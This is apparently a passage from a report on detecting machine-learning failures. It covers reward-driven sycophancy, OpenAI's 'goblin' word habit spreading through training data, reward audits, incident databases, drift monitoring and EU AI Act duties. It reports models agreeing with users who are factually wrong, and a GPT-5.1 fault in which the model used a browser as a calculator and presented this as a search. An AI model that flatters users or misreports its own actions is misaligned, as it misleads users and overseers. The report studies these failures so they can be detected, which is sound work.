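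Developers also use language models as judges, which can introduce the same bias without any human rater. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rules for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request did not mention agreement, but the rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on 20 such sets of rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 random ones had mixed effects.

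Ordinary benchmarks may miss such changes. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which five models trained to sound warmer made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on consequential tasks, with little or no drop in their standard benchmark scores.

### Where the goblins came from

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

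The first clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses. An internet trend would have spread the word more evenly across personalities. But the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, so the prompt alone might have explained the difference.

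OpenAI then compared how its rewards scored answers to the same task with and without the creature words. It found that one reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score the answers with creatures higher. This happened in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. If the creature words had no effect on the score, the figure would be about 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21. Even with 21, a share this high would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time, if the datasets were independent.

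Comparing answers to the same task controls for topic, since a question about a fantasy game will bring up goblins whatever the reward. It does not show that the reward favoured the word itself, because playful answers may have scored well for their tone and also mentioned goblins often. Scoring the same answer again with "goblin" replaced by an ordinary word would distinguish between these explanations.

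In the third step, OpenAI examined the mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy personality. It tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

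Finally, the company searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, while most of the frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes the following loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
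4. Those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them uses the word even more readily.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but by then it had already started training GPT-5.5. When employees noticed mentions of goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, the company added an instruction to suppress them.

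The evidence for the first three steps is good, but the last two are less certain. OpenAI found the words in GPT-5.5's training examples but did not report how many there were, how many came from Nerdy answers, or how GPT-5.5 would have behaved without them. The reward may also have been active during part of GPT-5.5's training, which would explain some of the increase without a loop through the examples. Training two copies of a model, one with the suspect examples and one without, would show whether the examples contributed to the increase.

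The specification gap was in the reward, which was meant to encourage a personality but also encouraged one of its mannerisms. The missing record came later, when the example answers probably had no label linking them to the Nerdy reward, since OpenAI found them by searching for words. Without such a label, each model's developers see only ordinary example answers, and a habit from an optional personality can become part of the default model.

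### Testing each written rule

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

The Model Spec's rule on flattery is specific enough to test because it requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. A tester can ask whether a medicine is safe, ask again with "I'm sure it's harmless" added, and compare the facts in the two answers. This is a contrastive test, like shifting the times in a patient's record by six hours.

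Excessive agreement is harder to measure on matters of opinion because agreeing with the user is often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first label each claim as valid, contested or invalid, among other categories, and then count only the cases where the model fails to challenge a claim it should. Their automated grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

The test should also include the features that real users switch on. OpenAI thought memory had sometimes made the flattery worse. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were artificial, so the size of the effect for real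 users could be quite different.

A test is more useful when a developer repeats it for every version. Anthropic runs roughly 4,000 automated investigations on each of its models and scores them for sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Wu and colleagues report an average of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5.

### Auditing the rewards

A reward audit is a way to look for the problem before training has changed the model much. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common in answers to a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for answers with the trait than for answers without it. Here r is an answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors high rewards. When β is small, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two groups, and OpenAI did something similar with the goblins.

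Under stronger training, average rewards can mislead. Suppose every honest answer earns a reward of 1, while 95% of flattering answers earn 0 and the other 5% earn 5. Flattery then earns only 0.25 on average, so an auditor comparing averages would expect training to discourage it. With β at 0.5, training does make flattery slightly rarer. But the odds of flattery triple when β is 1, because the few high-scoring answers dominate. An auditor should therefore also check whether the trait is common among the highest-scoring answers.

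If an audit finds a problem, the developer can correct the reward instead of discarding it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example with three changes, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each flattering answer would keep flattery at 10%. The penalty has to apply only where the user is wrong, or it will also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

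### Following rare habits across versions

Somebody has to suspect a particular trait before auditing for it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI now looks for unexpected traits before a launch by replaying recent conversations. The company removes the old model's last answer from a conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and searches the results for bad behaviour. In a retrospective test, this method would have caught a fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

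The method's predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the method predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator fault per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, while the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and live systems. OpenAI also says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

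Detecting changes in verbal habits also takes large samples. Suppose an old model uses "goblin" in one of every 10,000 answers and a new one uses it 175% more often. In 100,000 replayed conversations, the expected counts are about 10 for the old model and 27 or 28 for the new one. That difference is convincing if the word was chosen in advance. But a developer who checks 50,000 words for equally significant changes would get around 200 false alarms, and would need about four times as many conversations to clearly distinguish the increase in "goblin" from them.

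Wu and colleagues suggest measuring two rates for each habit, the share of answers that contain it and the share in which it is unwarranted. The second requires human judgment, but it would distinguish unwarranted mentions of goblins from legitimate mentions of frogs. The developer also has to record which version of the model wrote each answer. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi corrected a model that kept repeating the same actions and released the replacement under the same name, so anyone who logged only the name would have mixed the two.

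### Labelling model-written examples

Whenever a model's answer becomes a training example, the developer can store the model version that wrote it, the system prompt and the reward that selected it. Like the lineage graphs described earlier, these records are easy to make at the time but hard to reconstruct later. With them, OpenAI could have pulled out every example written under the Nerdy prompt, including those that don't mention goblins.

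Filtering by word is a cruder remedy because it removes mentions of the creatures but leaves other traces of the same style, and it may delete a good answer about folklore. An instruction not to mention goblins has a similar weakness, and Wu and colleagues warn that lists of banned words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgments. A word filter would work especially poorly against flattery, because a model can endorse a bad decision without using any words of praise.

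## What organisations and regulators now check

Users complained about the flattery and the overfamiliar style that led to the goblins before OpenAI's own measurements gave it a reason to act. Several recent studies suggest that many failures are discovered this way, although the studies' figures are rough.

### How failures come to light

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, collected 36 publicly documented failures and classed 19 of them (53%) as "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert fired and somebody discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. These incidents came from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press. Bajaj also wrote 14 composite incidents, based on anonymised patterns from companies, to fill categories with few or no public examples. With these included, 52% of the 50 incidents were silent.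 Bajaj takes the similar percentages as a sign that the result is robust, but Bajaj both wrote and labelled the composites.

There are other reasons to treat Bajaj's count of 19 silent incidents out of 36 with caution. A second engineer classified 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj every time, but apparently did not judge whether they were silent. Five of the 19 are failures of evaluation, which Bajaj defines as silent, and without that category the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj also describes silent failures as taking weeks or months to discover, but the median time to detection for the 36 incidents is 72 hours, so the 19 cannot all have taken that long. One source is the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software and not machine learning. The sample was also not random, and even a random sample of 36 would leave the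 true share anywhere from about 37% to 68%.

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 failures of systems with several AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In a similar share of these incidents, 51%, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The study included only incidents with a documented root cause, so it leaves out unexplained failures.

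In one incident, a company's search tool found documents and a language model wrote answers from them. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new method for converting text to numbers, but the tool still converted users' queries with the old one. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

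A larger study, *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025), coded all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. The database is a public collection of reports drawn mainly from the news. Two researchers independently assigned each incident to one or more categories, then resolved their disagreements. Their agreement in practice rounds was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.71).

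| Category | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning data | 7.6% |
| Data management | 3.1% |
| Private data leaked by the model | 2.1% |
| Pretraining data | 0.5% |

Gao and colleagues point out that the database records what users see, so it under-reports problems with data. A reporter can see a car run a red light, but not the images its developers used for training. The figures therefore don't show that bad training data rarely cause failures. "Unreliable model" is also a symptom that any of the three causes could produce, and the study had no separate category for feedback loops.

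### Why these collections lack rates and causes

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of systems or decisions in use. The AI Incident Database includes only some of the failures and has no count of the systems or decisions. Its 440 cases of unreliable models would be alarming if they came from a thousand systems, but not if they came from ten million.

The partial count is also selective. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents and notes that the reports are almost all in English, that the press prefers surprising or controversial stories, and that a handful of people submitted hundreds of reports each. If half of all failures were silent, and 1% of those reached the database compared with 5% of the others, silent failures would make up only one in six entries.

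News reports also rarely explain how a system works. The database's editors began tagging companies' responses in 2023, but Richards and colleagues found only five official and proactive responses from a developer or deployer. In these, the companies promised improvement without explaining what they had learned. The Tempe crash is an exception because official investigators published the technical details. A later study used the public reports to identify 24 sources of risk.

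*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to find the cause of an incident, including the system's inputs and outputs, its exact version, and a log of changes between versions. Companies seldom volunteer this information because much of it is private or commercially sensitive. The organisation that runs the system is therefore much better placed to find the cause, if it kept the records.

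### An order of work for an organisation

The following procedure combines lessons from the failures described so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

The first step is to decide who owns the specification. For the readmission model, this should be a senior clinician, because the developers cannot decide whether the hospital wants to know the risk with or without a nurse's call. The owner writes down the decision the score will inform, the quantity it should predict, the patients it covers and the treatment it assumes. Vague rules don't help much. One engineer told Gao and colleagues about a ban on any "untrusted third-party library" that did not clearly define the term, and 79% of the 86 developers in their survey agreed that interpreting risk policies was a challenge.

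Bajaj proposes that organisations also set a maximum failure rate before they choose a model, such as 1 per 1,000 requests for credit decisions and 5 per 1,000 for a customer chatbot. Each serious failure can count as up to three. This is a sensible way to make organisations decide how much risk they will accept, but undetected failures do not count towards the limit, so a low rate may only mean that nobody looked for failures. In one example, Bajaj also says that a credit system has used 50% of its allowance, but the formula gives 5%.

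Second, the hospital sets up the log before launch. For every prediction, it records the same items as in the blood pressure model's log, plus any random draw. For every model version, it records the data sources, the filters and the training method.

The hospital also has to decide how long to keep these records. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. That may be enough to investigate a single bad answer, but a feedback loop can be seen only over several retrainings. A hospital that retrains every year needs at least two or three years of records. To protect privacy, it could delete most of the older inputs and keep only the scores, versions, actions and outcomes.

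Third, the owner decides which tests can block a launch and sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Label audits, stress tests, searches for copied data and, for chat assistants, reward audits detect different faults, so a good result on one should not compensate for a failure on another. A test that cannot block a launch may do little good. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering model, but these did not stop its launch. Some developers test much less thoroughly. One told Gao and colleagues that the team picked questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe.

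After launch, the organisation monitors inputs, scores, actions and outcomes separately. It also needs someone to read complaints, which are one of the main ways people discover silent failures. Yet collecting user feedback was the least common practice in Gao and colleagues' survey, and 12.8% of the developers never did it.

Automatic checks between components can catch some silent failures sooner. Paul and Nandy built a six-component test system and deliberately introduced faults. Their checks caught 73% of the silent failures and typically added 0.12 seconds to a request. One check required an average similarity of at least 0.62 between the query and the retrieved documents. That threshold would have caught the faulty index, where the average was 0.41, but other systems may need a different one.

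Somebody on duty needs the authority to roll back a deployed model without waiting for a meeting. The rollback plan should name the version to restore and explain what staff should do in the meantime. For example, if a hospital withdraws its readmission model, nurses should keep calling the same kinds of patients, because stopping the calls would cause more readmissions. A rollback also doesn't remove the records that the faulty model influenced, and the hospital may train its next model on them unless it has labelled them by model version.

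| Failure | Early sign | Record needed | Test | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gap | Scores are good, but staff or users object | The goal, target, assumed treatment and conditions of use | Compare scores with other measures of the goal, and run stress tests | Staff distrust a correct but unfamiliar result |
| Missing provenance | Accuracy is much lower at a new site | The source, date, collection method and version of each record | Search for copies, and test on data of known origin | The new site has harder cases |
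| Feedback loop | Outcomes change mainly for people whose treatment the model affected | The score, rule, action, outcome and model version | Vary predictions or actions at random | People flagged in an unusually bad week recover without help |

### What a drift alarm can detect

An ordinary drift alarm compares recent data with data from a reference period. A common measure is the population stability index. The analyst sorts cases into bins and calculates

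PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of cases in bin i during the reference period and qᵢ is the recent share. The index is zero if nothing has changed. A common rule of thumb is to investigate values above 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a major change.

Suppose the readmission rate in the hospital's high-risk group falls from 40% to 20% after launch. With one bin for readmitted patients and another for the rest, the index is

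(0.2 − 0.4) ln(0.2/0.4) + (0.8 − 0.6) ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.20.

The index is high enough to investigate, but it would be the same if a new drug had halved the readmissions and the calls had done nothing, because the formula contains only the two rates. The nurses should continue the calls if they caused the improvement, but can probably stop if the drug caused it.

A small group of patients who get no call, chosen at random, would reveal the difference:

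| Cause of the improvement | Readmissions with a call | Readmissions without a call |
|---|---|---|
| The calls | 20% | 40% |
| The drug | 20% | 20% |
| Both, with the drug reducing the risk to 30% and the calls reducing it further | 20% | 30% |

If the hospital is unwilling to withhold calls, it can compare patients just above and just below the 30% threshold for calls, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose each group has 200 patients, and about 30% of each would return with neither a call nor the drug. If the calls halve the risk, about 60 patients return from the group below the threshold and about 30 from the group above it. If the drug halves everyone's risk, about 30 return from each group.

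This comparison uses the old scores, the threshold and the outcomes, so it can partly make up for a missing record of the calls. But it measures the effect only near the threshold, and it can mislead if nurses often ignore the rule or if another programme uses the same cut-off. If the hospital kept neither the scores nor a record of the calls, monitoring could not separate the two explanations. Bajaj calls this kind of failure structurally undetectable, to distinguish it from failures that installing a suitable monitor would reveal.

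A system can fail without setting off an alarm. The advertising loop, for example, produced no mismatch for an alarm to detect. Alarms can also be too frequent. A team that checks 200 inputs every week at the 1% significance level will get about two false alarms a week even if nothing changes, and may soon start to ignore them.

### How a review separates the causes

After a failure, the reviewers first preserve the model, its settings, its training data and the logs. Then they try to change one thing at a time:

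1. Check whether the software did what its written requirements demanded. If it did not, there may be an ordinary bug.
2. Ask whether a model that predicted the recorded label perfectly would also have failed. If so, the specification has a gap.
3. Trace the relevant training records to their sources, and retrain without any doubtful ones. If the failure disappears, those records probably caused it. If nobody can trace them, the review has found a provenance gap, even if it cannot show that the gap caused the failure.
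4. Retrain on cases that earlier models did not influence. If the failure disappears, a feedback loop is likely.

For the fourth step, recent cases from a random comparison group are better than records from before the first launch. The older records also predate any new drugs or population changes, so retraining on them mixes the model's effect with the effects of those changes.

Reviewers should complete all the steps even if they find a fault early. In the readmission example, the calls would still have stopped if the model had predicted the year 1 outcomes perfectly, so the specification had a gap. The missing record of calls was a second fault, which the hospital might partly repair from its telephone bills. A model retrained on the year 0 records would predict a 40% risk again, which suggests a feedback loop.

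Some reviews will not reach a firm conclusion. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause of GPT-4o's flattery was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had full access to the system. It is better to record such a case as unresolved than to choose the most plausible cause and fix only that one.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the detailed duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as AI in certain regulated products. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed.

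Article 10 of the EU AI Act addresses data origins, specification gaps and feedback loops to some extent. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers' data practices must cover the origin of the data and the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Providers must also examine possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

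Article 15 deals with feedback loops more directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. In an example from the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a hiring assistant is biased against one group of applicants, and retraining on its own output makes the bias worse.

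The wording of Article 15 may be too narrow to cover some of the loops described earlier. The readmission model was accurate when the hospital launched it, so its feedback loop did not start with a biased output. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if the provider freezes it and replaces it once a year. Article 10 would still apply to the data used for each replacement.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor AI systems after sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, they must have a written plan and must systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems, which could reveal that two hospital models are distorting each other's data. But the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities. This data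 may well include patrol logs, which are needed to properly test a crime-prediction system for feedback.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The standards matter because providers that follow them will be presumed to comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains.

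The postponement's effect on Article 72 is less clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 10 and 15, while Article 72 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections also contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 72 should have little practical effect until those rules apply.

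### Training-data summaries and planned model changes

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, to publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission's template covers the main data sources, including the most heavily used web domains, data from users and synthetic data. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

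Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required similar disclosures from developers of generative AI systems available to the public in the state. They must publish a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of the datasets, when the data were collected, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. Such a summary could show that a chat assistant was trained on other models' answers, but it would be much too coarse to reveal that a mathematics dataset contains more than a third of a benchmark's questions.

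Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a medical device that uses AI. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for collecting data, retraining and testing, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For a sepsis model, the plan would be a good place to explain how the manufacturer will handle outcomes that earlier alerts have changed.

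### What authorities have enforced

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no provider can yet have broken them. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited uses and transparency began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's account of progress up to July 2026 lists guidelines, a code of practice and newly appointed authorities, but no penalties.

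National supervision was also late. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points. Three other notifications awaited a final national decision.

The American rules are weaker in some respects. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, and the FDA's guidance is not legally binding, although manufacturers generally need new permission for significant changes outside an authorised plan.

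### Paperwork or better detection

Critics can reasonably argue that these duties will mostly produce paperwork. The maker of the care-management algorithm could have met part of Article 10 by writing down its assumption that spending measures medical need, and still sold the same product. Records can also be overlooked, as when some of the COVID-19 developers used images of small children even though the patients' ages were available. And documents can mainly protect the people who write them. One developer told Gao and colleagues that disclaimers were a way to avoid responsibility for failures.

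An auditor can test an assumption that is written down. If the algorithm's maker had recorded that the algorithm used spending to measure medical need, a hospital could have compared the scores with patients' illnesses before using them. Records of where data came from and what actions followed each prediction are even more valuable, because nobody can reliably reconstruct this information later. Developers in Gao and colleagues' survey rated poor documentation as one of their two biggest challenges, so many would probably benefit from better records.

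There is therefore a strong case that logs and records of data origins improve detection, but a much weaker one for short public summaries. Even good logs help only if somebody analyses them, and none of Articles 10, 15 and 72 gives independent researchers access to a provider's records. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the care-management algorithm only because they had unusually good access to its data.

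How well monitoring detects feedback loops will depend a lot on the template for monitoring plans, which the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. If the template requires a record of what people did after each prediction, providers will have some of the data they need to detect these loops. If it requires only accuracy over time, the provider of a readmission model could comply fully even if its retrained model led staff to stop the calls that had prevented readmissions.
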